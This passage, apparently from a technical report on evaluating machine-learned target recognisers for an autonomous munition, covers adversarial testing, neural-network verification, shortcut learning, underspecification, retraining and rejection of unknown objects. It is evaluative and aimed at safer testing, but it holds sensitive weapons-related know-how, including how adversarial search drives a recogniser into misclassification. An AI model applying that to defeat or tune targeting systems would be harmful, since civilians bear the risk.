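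To find worst cases, testers use adversarial search, in which the result of each test determines the next one. Suppose that in a simulated scene the recogniser gives a bus a score of 0.30, below the 0.6 threshold for reporting a target. The search program lowers the sun a little and the score rises to 0.38. It then tries lowering the sun further and turning the bus slightly, keeping any change that raises the score, until the recogniser reports a target. If the program has access to the weights, it can work faster by calculating which small change to each pixel would raise the score most. This works like training, except that the image changes and the weights stay fixed.

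A successful search for failures proves that they exist but doesn't show how common they are. Finding 50 bad scenes may mean that failures are common or that the search was good. A search that finds nothing is even weaker evidence, because a better search might find a failure.

The search tools described in the guidebook also require an accredited simulator. According to the guidebook, learned models can be sensitive to features of the data that people would consider irrelevant, so a simulator can look convincing and still produce the wrong failures. Testers can compare the simulator with live flights at only a limited number of points. Where they have no live data and the system's behaviour may be highly nonlinear, they cannot validate the simulator and must again rely on assumptions about how the system behaves between test points.

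### What formal verification proves

Formal verification replaces sampling with a mathematical proof that covers every input in a region. For image recognisers, the usual claim concerns one image *x* with a known label:

for every image *x*′ in which no pixel differs from *x* by more than *ε*, the network gives the correct label

Verification programs calculate ranges instead of single values. If a neuron computes 2*a* − *b*, where *a* lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and *b* between 0.1 and 0.3, its output must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. The program carries such ranges through the network layer by layer. If the final score for a picture of a bus can't exceed 0.55, no permitted change to the picture can make the munition report the bus at a threshold of 0.6. The ranges are often too wide, because *a* and *b* may depend on the same pixels and never reach their extremes together. The program then splits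 the problem into smaller cases and tries again, which can take a very long time.

These tools have improved quickly. As an example of what was feasible, the February 2025 guidebook gave a network of 10,000 neurons, verified in 2018. An annual competition compares the current tools. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes 25 sets of problems, and there were 30 a year later. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the claim in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. Contributors chose the problems and sometimes left out the easiest ones, so this result is not a success rate for networks in general.

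Most of the networks were small by current standards, with between a few hundred and a few million weights. The largest had 138 million, but some of its problems allowed only one pixel to change. The object detector was a cut-down version of a common design and worked on images of 52 by 52 pixels.

Obtaining proofs also currently means accepting lower accuracy. The table shows results for three of the networks, which their developers trained to make proofs easier. Both picture collections are standard research sets of small photographs, and 1/255 is one step on a scale of 256 brightness levels.

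| Picture collection | Largest change per pixel | Correct on the original pictures | Correct and proved for every allowed change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% |

The proofs also have technical gaps. Many assume exact arithmetic, but computers round, so a result very close to the boundary may not hold on the munition's hardware. The verifiers can also contain bugs. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 answers from the fourth-placed tool that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample.

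The main limitation is that each proof covers only a small region around a test image. A change of 8/255 is barely visible, whereas driving the same bus 10 metres along the road changes many pixels by far more. One set of problems in the 2026 competition concerns camera movement, with shifts of about a hundredth of a millimetre. The gust moved the munition half a metre between two flights, which is 50,000 times as far. A photograph of another bus in another valley lies outside all these regions, however many test images the engineers have verified. Each proof also starts from a labelled image, so it can't supply the right answer for scenery that nobody has labelled.

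Verification is more useful for control functions with few inputs. A long-standing set of verification problems uses 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has 300 neurons and only five inputs, so a proof can cover a wide range of real situations. In another set, the task is to determine whether a small drone with a learned controller remains stable throughout a region of flight conditions. A second small network approximates the drone's physics, so the proof applies to the real drone only to the extent that the approximation is accurate. Engineers might prove something similar about the munition's flight policy if its inputs were position and speed but not the camera image.

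To verify a network against more than tiny pixel changes, some researchers attach an image generator to it. In one set of problems, the generator produces the view from a car with another vehicle ahead. One number sets the distance to that vehicle and four others vary the surroundings. A proof over a range of these five numbers covers every image the generator can produce within that range, including images that differ in most of their pixels. The proof does not cover snow or camouflage netting if the generator never learned to produce them, so its value in the field depends on the images used to train the generator.

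## How behaviour depends on the training data

The munition's recogniser depends on its training images even more directly than a proof about generated pictures does, because those images shape its output for every scene.

### Data as part of the design

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) explains that AI-enabled systems derive their decision logic from patterns in training data. The department's February guidebook adds that a system's behaviour may depend more on its training data than on the algorithms that use them. The data are therefore part of a munition's design, so relabelling a training image changes that design.

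A machine-learned function can be defective even when its code is correct. Suppose the munition reports buses with luggage on the roof as troop carriers. Engineers could read the whole program without finding a mistake, because its arithmetic is correct. The cause may be a few wrong labels in the training archive, or a lack of buses with luggage. Too many examples of one kind can also cause errors. The guidebook calls this "giraffing", after models trained on so many images of giraffes that they report giraffes where there are none.

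Correcting the training data can change answers that seem unrelated, because the model uses the same weights for every image. For example, a tiny recogniser adds 0.4 to an image's score for a flat roof and 0.3 for large wheels, and reports a target if the score reaches 0.6. It misses a new troop carrier with a flat roof and small wheels, which scores only 0.4. Training on pictures of this carrier raises the weight for a flat roof to 0.6. The recogniser now reports the carrier, but it also reports every flat-roofed bus.

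Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, measured such an effect in radar images of 40 civilian vehicle models. Networks trained only on views from 15 degrees above the ground identified 22.4% of vehicles seen from 60 degrees. Shaya then replaced half of the training images of 30 models with 60-degree views. The other ten models kept as many 15-degree images as before, but accuracy on them at 60 degrees fell to 9.0%, and the networks mistook 89.5% of those 60-degree images for one of the 30 models. Shaya's explanation is that the networks had learned to treat the steep view itself as a sign of those 30 models.

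### Shortcut learning

A network learns whatever separates the labels in its training data. Shortcut learning means relying on a feature that happens to accompany the label, such as the background, the season or a flaw in the sensor, instead of the object. If every tank in the image archive stood in snow and every bus in sunshine, a recogniser could label every image correctly by detecting snow.

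The best-documented military case is MSTAR, a public collection of 1990s radar images of ten types of military vehicle. Networks correctly identify the vehicle in about 99% of its test images. Shaya blanked out the middle of every image, including the vehicle, and trained a network on the narrow frame of ground that remained. The network still identified the vehicle correctly 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. *Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment* (2023) attributes the problem to how the data were collected, because all the images of one vehicle type often had the same background.

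Shaya's result proves that a vehicle can be identified from the background, but not that a network trained on whole images relies on it. Belloni and colleagues, whom Shaya cites, had earlier tested this more directly. When they erased the background from the test images, the accuracy of a network trained on whole images fell from 98% to 33%. Part of that drop may have occurred because the network had not been trained on images with blank backgrounds.

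Testing in new places avoids this difficulty. Shaya trained networks on images of the civilian vehicles on sandstone and bare soil, then tested the networks on factory, urban and woodland scenes. Shaya used the same kind of image to train and test each network.

| What the network saw | Accuracy in the training scenes | Accuracy in new scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |
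| Vehicle only | 94.7% | 30.8% |

Hiding the background improved accuracy in new scenes by 8 percentage points, so the background had been misleading the network. But accuracy with the vehicle alone also collapsed, which means that the background explains only part of the failure. (The "vehicle only" images included some ground close to the vehicle, so its share may be larger than 8 points.)

An ordinary test can't reveal a shortcut if the test images contain it too. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) found that reliance on the background barely lowers scores on the standard MSTAR test, where training and test backgrounds are alike. Pretraining on large numbers of radar images doesn't help either. Shaya found that a network pretrained this way scored 79.2% on MSTAR with the vehicle hidden, compared with 73.3% for one pretrained on photographs.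 Shaya recommends that developers train two extra networks, one on backgrounds and one on vehicles, and publish both scores. For the munition, a high background score would let the army spot a possible problem with its archive before any flight test.

### Underspecification

Even an archive without such flaws may not determine what the network learns. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, gave the first systematic account of this problem, though earlier researchers had described parts of it. One of their examples is an epidemic. At first, infections grow at the rate

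*β* − 1/*D*

where *β* is the rate of transmission and *D* is the number of days for which a person remains infectious. If infections grow by 0.3 per day, *β* = 0.5 with *D* = 5 fits the data perfectly, and so does *β* = 0.4 with *D* = 10. Yet the model predicts that about 23% of the population will be infected at the peak in the first case and about 40% in the second. The early data can't show which forecast is right.

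A training process is underspecified if it can produce many different networks with nearly the same held-out score (the score on images that developers set aside from the training collection). These networks may behave differently under distribution shift, when conditions in use differ from those in the training data. For example, one version of a munition's recogniser might rely on turrets and another on track marks in mud. If both scored 90% on the held-out images, the developers would have no reason to prefer the first.

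Underspecification differs from a shortcut that improves the score on the data. If using the background gives the best score, every network trained on the data should have the same defect. An underspecified training process produces networks with different defects, and which one the army gets depends on chance.

D'Amour and colleagues tested for this by training the same network repeatedly and changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights, among other things. They first checked that the held-out scores were nearly equal, then ran stress tests under changed conditions. The table gives their results for 50 copies of ResNet50 on ImageNet photographs, on versions of those photographs altered as strongly as the test allowed, and on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual positions and settings.

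| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation among the 50 networks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

The networks' scores on ordinary photographs were little help in predicting which would do best on altered ones. Still, the differences between networks were much smaller than the average drop in score. All 50 did badly on pixelated photographs, so choosing a different random seed would not have fixed the problem. Despite having similar average scores, a pair of networks gave different answers for 51% of ObjectNet images on average, compared with 25% of ordinary photographs from the same categories.

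A medical experiment is closer to the munition's situation. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten networks to detect eye disease in photographs from several types of camera, then tested them on a type absent from training. Performance varied more between the networks on the new camera than on the standard test. Two of the networks produced scores that matched the real frequency of disease about equally well on each familiar camera, but the two differed markedly in how well their scores matched it on the new one. If an army switched camera suppliers, its recogniser's scores could likewise stop matching the real frequency of targets.

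Work from 2025 and 2026 has found that randomness in training can have effects of very different sizes. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, trained a speech recogniser with six different random seeds. The error rates differed by 0.04 percentage points on recordings like those in training and by 8.57 points on a different collection. The model with the lowest error rate on the familiar recordings had the highest on the other collection. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) reports that models of similar accuracy gave conflicting predictions for up to about half of the test cases.

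By contrast, *More with Less* (2026) compared two seeds of a large model for overhead imagery on 25 benchmarks and tasks. Their scores differed by 0.014 on average, about a seventh of the average gain from training. Two seeds are too few to rule out a third that scores much worse, but the result suggests that some large models vary little between seeds.

Formally proved robustness can also vary with the random seed used in training. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) measured the extent to which a network's answers provably withstand small changes to an image. Across only ten seeds, this measure had a standard deviation of 28.8%, and the gap between the best and worst seed was 83%. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) used model checking, an exhaustive mathematical analysis, to confirm that several control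 policies behaved identically in one environment, but found that they behaved differently once conditions changed.

Since the size of the effect is hard to predict, testers have to measure it. They could ask the contractor to train ten copies of the munition's recogniser from different random seeds and test them all in snow. If their scores vary widely, the archive leaves winter performance to chance, and adding winter images might reduce the variation. The army must also test the copy it intends to field, because a stress test's result applies only to the network tested and not to the method that produced it, as D'Amour and colleagues point out. Variation between seeds also matters when contractors compete. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) calculates that it raises the amount of evidence needed to claim that one model is better than another.

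### The 2021 Air Force account

Many writers illustrate these dangers with a US Air Force experiment in which a target recogniser was right about 25% of the time but 90% confident. The source is Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, which reports remarks by Major General Daniel Simpson, then the Air Force's assistant deputy chief of staff for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance. Air & Space Forces Magazine's news digest, *Radar Sweep* (2021), listed the article on 13 December.

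According to Simpson, the experimental program first received data from a sensor that looked at a slant for one surface-to-surface missile, and then from another that looked for several missiles from almost directly above. On the second sensor's data, the program was accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the time", although "it was confident that it was right 90 percent of the time". He attributed the poor performance to the training data rather than the algorithm.

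The article doesn't name the program or give the number of images, and it cites no written report. It doesn't define "accurate", so the 25% could be a detection rate, a share of correct reports or something else. It says the program performed well under its original conditions but gives no figure. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed between the two data sets, which is more than the "subtle tweak" Defense One describes, and readers can't tell from the account which change caused the failure.

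Some retellings of Simpson's account contain errors. *Problemas en reconocimiento de blancos por parte de la inteligencia artificial*, from Argentina's defence university (UNDEF), gives 90% as the program's accuracy in good conditions, but that figure was the program's confidence in its own answers. Military Times describes the 25% figure as the result "in real conditions", although Simpson described only a change of data. HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting* calls the surface-to-surface missile a surface-to-air missile.

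A drop of this size is plausible. In Shaya's radar experiments, average accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. But the task was to distinguish 40 vehicle models, so the similarity to Simpson's 25% is a coincidence. Simpson's account is good evidence that a senior officer saw a recogniser fail confidently on unfamiliar data, but it can't be used to estimate how often military recognisers do so.

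### Retraining the munition to add a vehicle

Suppose the enemy fields a new eight-wheeled troop carrier, which the munition's recogniser usually misses. The developers add 2,000 labelled images of it to the archive, retrain the network and deliver version 2. The army then has to decide how much of its evidence about version 1 still applies to version 2.

A patch to ordinary code is easier to assess than retraining. When the programmers correct the mistyped 20 to 200 in the arming rule, they can compare the two files to confirm that only one number changed, then trace every function that uses it. The flight software doesn't use that number, so its earlier test results still apply. Engineers rerun old tests anyway because patches sometimes have unexpected side effects, but they can usually explain why most of the program should behave as before. Retraining may change every weight in the recogniser,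 and nobody can identify a group of weights that deals only with troop carriers.

| Evidence about version 1 | Does it count for version 2? |
|---|---|
| Battery and warhead tests | Yes, if the new network draws no more power |
| Tests of the hand-written limit on where the munition may dive | Yes, if that code and its inputs are unchanged |
| Recorded footage and its ground truth | Yes, as material for new tests |
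| Detection and false alarm rates | Only as a baseline for comparison |
| Trials without a false engagement | No, the count starts again |
| Proofs about the network | No, engineers must run the verification program again |
| Flights in which troops used the whole weapon | Partly: they still show whether the controls are usable, but not how often version 2 finds its target |

Regression tests, which repeat old tests on a new version, restore much of the test evidence that retraining invalidates. Testers can replay all stored footage through version 2 overnight. If the footage was good enough to test version 1 and the developers haven't trained on it, it is an equally good test of version 2. But each time developers adjust the network in response to the results, the footage becomes a less independent test.

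The testers should compare individual answers as well as totals. Version 1, at a threshold of 0.6, wrongly reported 20 of 1,000 civilian vehicles. Suppose version 2 also wrongly reports 20, but only 8 of them are the same vehicles. The false alarm rate is still 2%, but version 2 has corrected 12 mistakes and made 12 new ones. If nine of the new ones are long buses seen from behind, the munition has become more dangerous on roads that such buses use.

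To check whether the new images caused this, developers can retrain version 1 on its original archive with another seed. If that also produces about 12 new false alarms, but scattered among different vehicles, retraining alone accounts for much of the turnover, and the new images probably account for the buses. A few more seeds would make the comparison more convincing. Developers can run this check only if they have kept the original data. The February guidebook warns that data collected from the internet may later become unavailable, which would make the training set impossible to recreate.

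Stored footage can't reveal errors in scenes that nobody recorded, but Shaya's experiment suggests where to look for them. If all 2,000 images of the new carrier came from drones flying high over snow, version 2 may treat a steep view of snow as a sign of a troop carrier. Testers should film buses and lorries from the same angle in the same weather, because the old footage may not include such scenes.

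Developers could also leave version 1 frozen and add a second network that recognises only the new carrier. The munition would report a target if either network did. It would still report every tank that version 1 reported, so the old detection rate would remain valid as a minimum. If the second network wrongly reports 0.5% of civilian vehicles, the combined false alarm rate on the same footage would be at most 2.5%. This preserves more of the old evidence than retraining does, but it requires more computing aboard the munition and probably causes more false alarms.

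Evidence from live flights is the hardest to replace. *Test Design Policies and Practices* (Beyrodt, 2023), a set of slides by a test design director, calls continuous operational testing of systems with AI "not executable" and instead includes AI regression tests in the follow-on testing of a delivered system. The February guidebook predicts that frequent retraining will make fixed test configurations "a thing of the past". It therefore advises programmes to keep paying for test teams and equipment that they might have cut after fielding a conventional weapon.

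An update may also need a new senior review. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires one if an approved autonomous weapon's algorithms or intended targets change so substantially that they fall outside the earlier approval. Adding the carrier may not change the munition's approved targets, since it was already allowed to attack any armoured fighting vehicle. It is harder to say whether a retrained network is a substantially different algorithm, because its outputs change but its code may not.

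## Objects and conditions the system was never trained on

Until the developers retrained the munition's recogniser, it had to classify the enemy's new troop carrier without any training images of that vehicle. Any weapon that stays in service long enough will encounter such objects, so testers need to find out beforehand how it responds to them.

### New conditions, unknown classes and sensor faults

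An image can be unfamiliar for several reasons, which call for different responses.

| What is unfamiliar | Example | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| A known object in new conditions | A T-72 in snow, when every training image of a T-72 shows summer | Report a target |
| An unknown class, a kind of object for which the recogniser has no trained label | A combine harvester, when the archive contains no farm machinery | Report no target, or report that the object is unknown |
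| A sensor fault | A failing image chip that fills the picture with noise | Discard the image and warn the operator, whatever is in view |

The new troop carrier was also an unknown class, but the infantry commanders wanted to attack it. A munition that ignored every unfamiliar image would therefore miss new enemy vehicles, as well as old ones in snow, while one that ignored no unfamiliar images might attack harvesters.

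Sensor faults are the easiest to test because engineers know the camera's parts and can list the ways each one fails. They can then smear the lens or switch off rows of pixels and observe how the system responds. There is no comparable list of the objects the system might encounter in the field.

### Why a classifier gives every object a trained label

Suppose one version of the recogniser names the type of vehicle and has three labels: tank, troop carrier and bus. The network calculates a raw score *z* for each label, and a formula called softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

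*p*(label) = e^*z*(label) / (sum of e^*z* over all labels)

The three probabilities always add up to 1. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *Electromagnetic Scattering Kernel Guided Reciprocal Point Learning for SAR Open-Set Recognition* that this leaves no probability for an unknown class. A harvester therefore has to be classified as a tank, a troop carrier or a bus.

The system can also assign the label with high confidence. If a real tank gets raw scores of 8, 5 and 4 for the three classes, softmax gives it a 94% probability of being a tank. A harvester that resembles none of the three classes might get −3, −6 and −7. These scores are all low, but softmax depends only on the differences between them, which are the same as for the real tank, so the harvester also gets a 94% probability of being a tank.

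The munition's actual recogniser has a label for "anything else", which helps with objects that resemble the examples developers collected for it. But no archive can contain every possible object, and a harvester with a long unloading pipe may resemble a tank more than it resembles the archive's buses and barns. *Learning and the Unknown*, a survey of research on the problem, argues that neither a catch-all label nor rejecting uncertain inputs is enough, because "uncertain is not unknown".

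An unknown object can even score higher than a real target. Suppose the network learned to separate tanks from buses in training by raising the score the further a tube sticks out of a vehicle. A harvester with a pipe longer than any gun barrel would then score higher on this feature than any tank.

Inkawhich (2023), in *A Global Model Approach to Robust Few-Shot SAR Automatic Target Recognition*, measured a network's confidence on unfamiliar inputs at the US Air Force Research Laboratory. The network learned seven types of military vehicle from 25 labelled radar images of each. It then processed new images of those vehicles and pictures of handwritten digits. In a random pair of one vehicle and one digit, the network was more confident about the vehicle only 22% of the time. With random noise in place of the digits, the figure was 21%, so a sensor fault that produces noise could also lead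 to a confident detection.

### Open-set recognition and open-space risk

In a closed-set test, every object belongs to a class the recogniser was trained to label. In an open-set test, some do not. *Multi-Domain Supervised Contrastive Learning for UAV Radio-Frequency Open-Set Recognition* (2025), which concerns the radio signals of drones, states the goal formally. With known classes 1 to *N*, the recogniser *f* should satisfy

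*f*(*x*) = the correct class, if *x* belongs to one of the classes 1 to *N*

*f*(*x*) = unknown, otherwise

Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues (2013), in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, gave the problem its first formal treatment. They measured how open a test is by counting classes:

openness = 1 − √( 2 × training classes / (testing classes + target classes) )

The target classes are the ones the recogniser has to identify. If a recogniser trains on ten vehicle types, has to identify all ten and encounters only those ten, openness is 0. If it encounters 40 types in total, openness is 37%, and with 190 it is 68%. Scheirer and colleagues expected openness to approach 100% for almost any unrestricted real-world problem. The measure ignores how closely unknown types resemble the targets, so 30 unknown types of haystack raise openness as much as 30 unknown types of harvester.

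They also defined open-space risk, the risk of labelling objects that are far from all training examples. Picture every possible object as a point in a space whose dimensions are measured features, such as length and height. Open space is the part that lies far from any training example. The recogniser reports a target in some region of the whole space, and

open-space risk = size of the reported region that lies in open space / size of the whole reported region

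Suppose the whole space has an area of 100 and the training tanks occupy an area of 5. A recogniser that draws one straight line between tanks and buses might report everything on the tank side, an area of 50. Its open-space risk is 45/50, or 90%. Scheirer and colleagues added a second line parallel to the first, so that the recogniser reports only the strip between them. If the strip has an area of 15, the risk falls to 10/15, or 67%. Moving the lines closer together would lower the risk further, but would eventually exclude some training tanks. Scheirer and colleagues therefore defined open-set recognition as minimising a weighted sum of open-space risk and errors on the training data.

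The definition does not specify how to measure distance. Pixel values are a poor choice, because moving a tank ten pixels to the left changes many of them without changing the tank. Rejection methods for neural networks therefore use the network's outputs or its internal features.

### Rejecting objects by output score

The simplest method uses the softmax probabilities:

1. The network calculates a probability for each label.
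2. The software takes the largest of them, *s*.
3. If *s* is at least a threshold *τ*, the software releases the label. Otherwise it reports "unknown".

Developers can set *τ* by running the network on fresh images of known vehicles and choosing the value that 95% of them reach.

With *τ* at 0.8, the method rejects a blurred vehicle whose class probabilities are 50%, 30% and 20%, but accepts the harvester, whose highest probability is 94%. In *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, Bendale and Boult (2016) describe the method as rejecting uncertain predictions, not unknown classes. They found that it helps somewhat but is relatively weak.

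Developers can improve detection of unfamiliar objects through outlier exposure, which means also training the network on unrelated images and teaching it to give every label the same probability for them. Inkawhich did this with about 100,000 radar images. Around 90% showed ships, and none showed the military vehicles in the test. Afterwards the network was more confident about the vehicle than the digit in 96% of pairs of vehicle and digit images, up from 22%, although it had seen no digits in training.

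### Rejecting objects by distance

Another approach measures how far an image is from the training examples inside the network. Just before the output, the network represents each image as a list of numbers, its features. The method works as follows:

1. Developers run the training images through the network and average the features for each class.
2. For a new image, the software calculates the distance from its features to the average of each class.
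3. If even the nearest average is further away than a set limit, the software reports "unknown".

Suppose there are only two features, and the averages are (10, 2) for tanks and (2, 9) for buses. Nearly all training tanks lie within 3 units of their average. A harvester at (14, 8) is 7.2 units from the tank average and 12.0 from the bus average, so the software rejects it. But a disarmed troop carrier that a farmer uses as a tractor might lie at (11, 3), only 1.4 units from the tank average, and the software would accept it as a tank.

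Bendale and Boult's version, OpenMax, fits a statistical distribution for extreme values to the distances of the training images furthest from each class average, rather than using one fixed limit for all classes. It uses these distributions to estimate the probability that a new image is an outlier, and moves a corresponding share of the class's score to an "unknown" label. Bendale and Boult acknowledge that small differences between similar classes do not show up in the averages. If the network knows one species of shark, for example, another species may lie too close to it for the method to reject.

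### How testers measure rejection

Researchers usually report two measures, and *SASep* (2025) uses both for recognising three-dimensional shapes. One is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a random known object scores higher than a random unknown one, where a higher score means "more likely to be known". A perfect method reaches 100% and guessing gives 50%. Inkawhich's 22% for handwritten digits is an AUROC.

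The other measure is the false positive rate at 95% detection. Testers set the threshold so that the software accepts 95% of known objects, then count the share of unknown objects it accepts as well. If it accepts 190 of 200 known vehicles and 40 of 100 unknown ones, the rate is 40%. ("Positive" here means "accepted as known", which need not mean "reported as a target".)

A system can have a respectable AUROC and still have a high false positive rate. *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data* (2024) includes a test on aircraft pictures in which the unknowns closely resembled the known classes. Score-based rejection reached an AUROC of 80.5%, but at 95% detection of the known classes, the software accepted 64% of the unknowns. A training method designed for this problem reduced that to 53%. In a test on car pictures, where the unknowns were unrelated images such as textures and scenery,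 the software accepted only 18%.

Both measures are more favourable than field use in one respect, because neither tests a threshold fixed in advance. The AUROC does not depend on any particular threshold, but a weapon has to use one. Testers choose the threshold for the false positive rate after seeing how the known test objects scored. *Cross-Receiver Open-Set Radio Frequency Fingerprinting via Structure-First Adaptation* (2026), which concerns identifying individual radio transmitters, distinguishes this rate from the share of unknowns accepted at a threshold fixed beforehand on the original equipment. An army should ask for the second figure. If snow lowers the scores of known tanks, a threshold fixed in summer will no longer accept 95% of them, and nobody in the field can reset it without knowing which vehicles are known tanks.

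### Experiments with held-out vehicles and ships

To create unknown classes, researchers usually remove some classes from an existing collection before training and put them back for the test. Inkawhich did this with the ten military vehicle types in MSTAR. In each run, seven randomly chosen types were known and the other three were unknown. The table shows average AUROCs for networks trained on 25 images of each known type.

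| Unfamiliar images | Ordinary training | With outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|
| The three held-out vehicle types | 81.7% | 84.0% |
| Simulated radar images, road background | 68.3% | 97.3% |
| Simulated radar images, grass background | 52.5% | 87.2% |
| Random noise | 21.3% | 99.5% |
| Handwritten digits | 22.2% | 95.8% |

Outlier exposure helped least with the held-out vehicles, which are the unknowns most like the targets. The simulated images may have been easier to reject partly because they were simulated. Results on MSTAR may also overstate how well the method works, since the ground around a vehicle in that dataset can reveal its type, and the network may have rejected some vehicles because the ground was unfamiliar. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), which presents a larger successor to MSTAR, says that results from the older collection cannot show that the recognition problem is solved, because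 its conditions are ideal.

Inkawhich also tested the network on known vehicles seen from 30 degrees above the ground, after it had trained on images taken from 17 degrees. The known vehicles at the new angle scored about as low as the unknown vehicles. A threshold strict enough to reject the unknown types would therefore also reject most known vehicles at the new angle, and loosening it to accept them would let many unknown vehicles through.

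Shaya tested a network with no rejection step on ten vehicle types that lacked training images at the test angle. The further the test angle was from the angles in their training images, the more often the network mistook these vehicles for one of the 30 types that did have images at that angle.

| Gap between training and test angle for the ten types | Mistaken for one of the 30 types |
|---|---|
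| 15 degrees | 26.4% |
| 30 degrees | 68.7% |
| 45 degrees | 89.5% |

The network correctly identified 69% to 86% of the images of the other 30, so a user would have thought it competent at that angle. Shaya suggests a remedy that doesn't require a better network. Since the sensor's angle is known, the software can check whether each candidate type has training images near that angle, and refer the image to an analyst if any type has none. This would catch gaps in the coverage of known vehicles, but not a harvester, because an unlisted type has no coverage to check.

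*Simultaneous Classification of Objects with Unknown Rejection (SCOUR) Using Infra-Red Sensor Imagery* (Cuellar, Brignac and colleagues, 2025) uses infrared images that the US Army released for developing target recognition. It adds a second network that checks the first network's decision, and compares the combination with three existing methods.

| Known types | Unknown types | AUROC, new method | AUROC, existing methods |
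|---|---|---|---|
| Five tracked vehicles | Six wheeled types | 79% | 53% to 67% |
| Six wheeled types | Five tracked vehicles | 87% | 45% to 80% |

In their initial experiment, with seven known and four unknown types, the new method reached 90%. The four unknowns were a pickup, an SUV, a T-72 tank and a ZSU-23 anti-aircraft gun. The 90% figure combines civilian and military vehicles, although accepting the pickup as a known military vehicle could lead to an attack on civilians, whereas rejecting the T-72 would mean a missed target.

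Awais, Reggiannini and colleagues (2026) report the newest ship results in *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification*. Using two collections of radar images, they trained classifiers on two of three ship types and treated the third as unknown. They tried six pretrained networks for each case, and the table gives the best AUROC.

| Collection | Unknown type | Output score | Distance to nearest class average |
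|---|---|---|---|
| FUSARShip | Cargo | 62.9% | 59.6% |
| FUSARShip | Fishing | 42.1% | 66.3% |
| FUSARShip | Tanker | 42.5% | 87.9% |
| OpenSARShip | Cargo | 45.8% | 57.9% |
| OpenSARShip | Fishing | 75.0% | 82.9% |
| OpenSARShip | Tanker | 58.4% | 48.0% |

Distance was the better method in four of the six cases, but no method was reliable. The distance method detected tankers well in one collection and did slightly worse than guessing in the other. Each entry in the table is for the network that did best in the test, so a navy that had to choose one network beforehand would probably do worse. Awais and colleagues also tried switching off random parts of the classifier and measuring how much its answers varied, but the results were close to guessing throughout.

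A classifier that is accurate on known classes may still be poor at rejecting unknown objects. Xiao and colleagues and Cuellar and colleagues both cite earlier research that found a strong correlation between accuracy on known classes and rejection of unknown ones. But when Cuellar and colleagues used a different network design in their initial experiment, accuracy on known vehicles rose from 82.9% to 83.8% while the AUROC for unknown ones fell from 90% to 82%. Awais and colleagues found that holding out cargo ships from FUSARShip produced the most balanced accuracy on known ships but some of the weakest detection of unknown ones.

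All these held-out tests were nearly closed, as measured by Scheirer and colleagues' formula. Openness was 9% in Inkawhich's test, 11% in Awais and colleagues', and between 12% and 21% in Cuellar and colleagues'. A valley with a few hundred kinds of vehicle and machine would be far more open, so the tests provide little evidence of how the methods would perform there.

### Theoretical limits on detecting the unknown

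The uneven results have a theoretical explanation. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) asked when a program trained only on known classes can learn to detect unknown ones. They call the task learnable if the detector's expected error approaches the lowest achievable as training data increase, whichever unknown classes from a stated range appear.

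They proved that this is impossible in general. One obstacle is overlap between familiar and unfamiliar objects. If a harvester under netting can produce the same image as a tank under netting, the best response depends on how common such harvesters are, and the training data don't contain that information.

Telling known types from unknown ones can be impossible even when the two do not overlap. Suppose length is the only clue, and the known vehicles in the training data measure 6.1, 6.4 and 6.9 metres. A new vehicle measuring 6.6 metres may be a known type whose length has not yet come up, or an unknown type that falls in the gap. More training data narrows the gaps but never closes them.

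Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, identified assumptions under which a system can learn to detect unknown objects. One is a minimum distance between known and unknown objects. If every unknown vehicle differs in length from every known one by more than 20 centimetres, anything within 20 centimetres of a training example must be known. With enough examples, nearly every known vehicle will be that close to a training example. Another sufficient assumption is that known and unknown objects do not overlap in their measurements and that the frequency of one or the other changes smoothly as those measurements change.

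These assumptions guarantee that the program will eventually find a good detector, but not that anyone can predict how many examples it will need. To make that number predictable, Garov and Chaudhuri also require a limit on how widely the known objects can vary. This matters for a contract because an army can't budget for an unknown number of images.

Fang and colleagues found that detection is also learnable for a standard type of neural network if known and unknown objects don't overlap and the number of possible inputs is finite. A digital camera can produce only finitely many images, but there are so many that the result is of little practical help. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one detection method to work everywhere.

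The theorems apply to a program that knows nothing about the unknown objects, so they do not show that a particular detector will fail on harvesters. An army can find out which vehicles are common in a region and collect pictures of them. But any general guarantee has to assume something about objects that nobody has examined. An enemy who disguises tanks as lorries deliberately violates the assumption of a minimum distance.

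### A requirement to reject unknown objects

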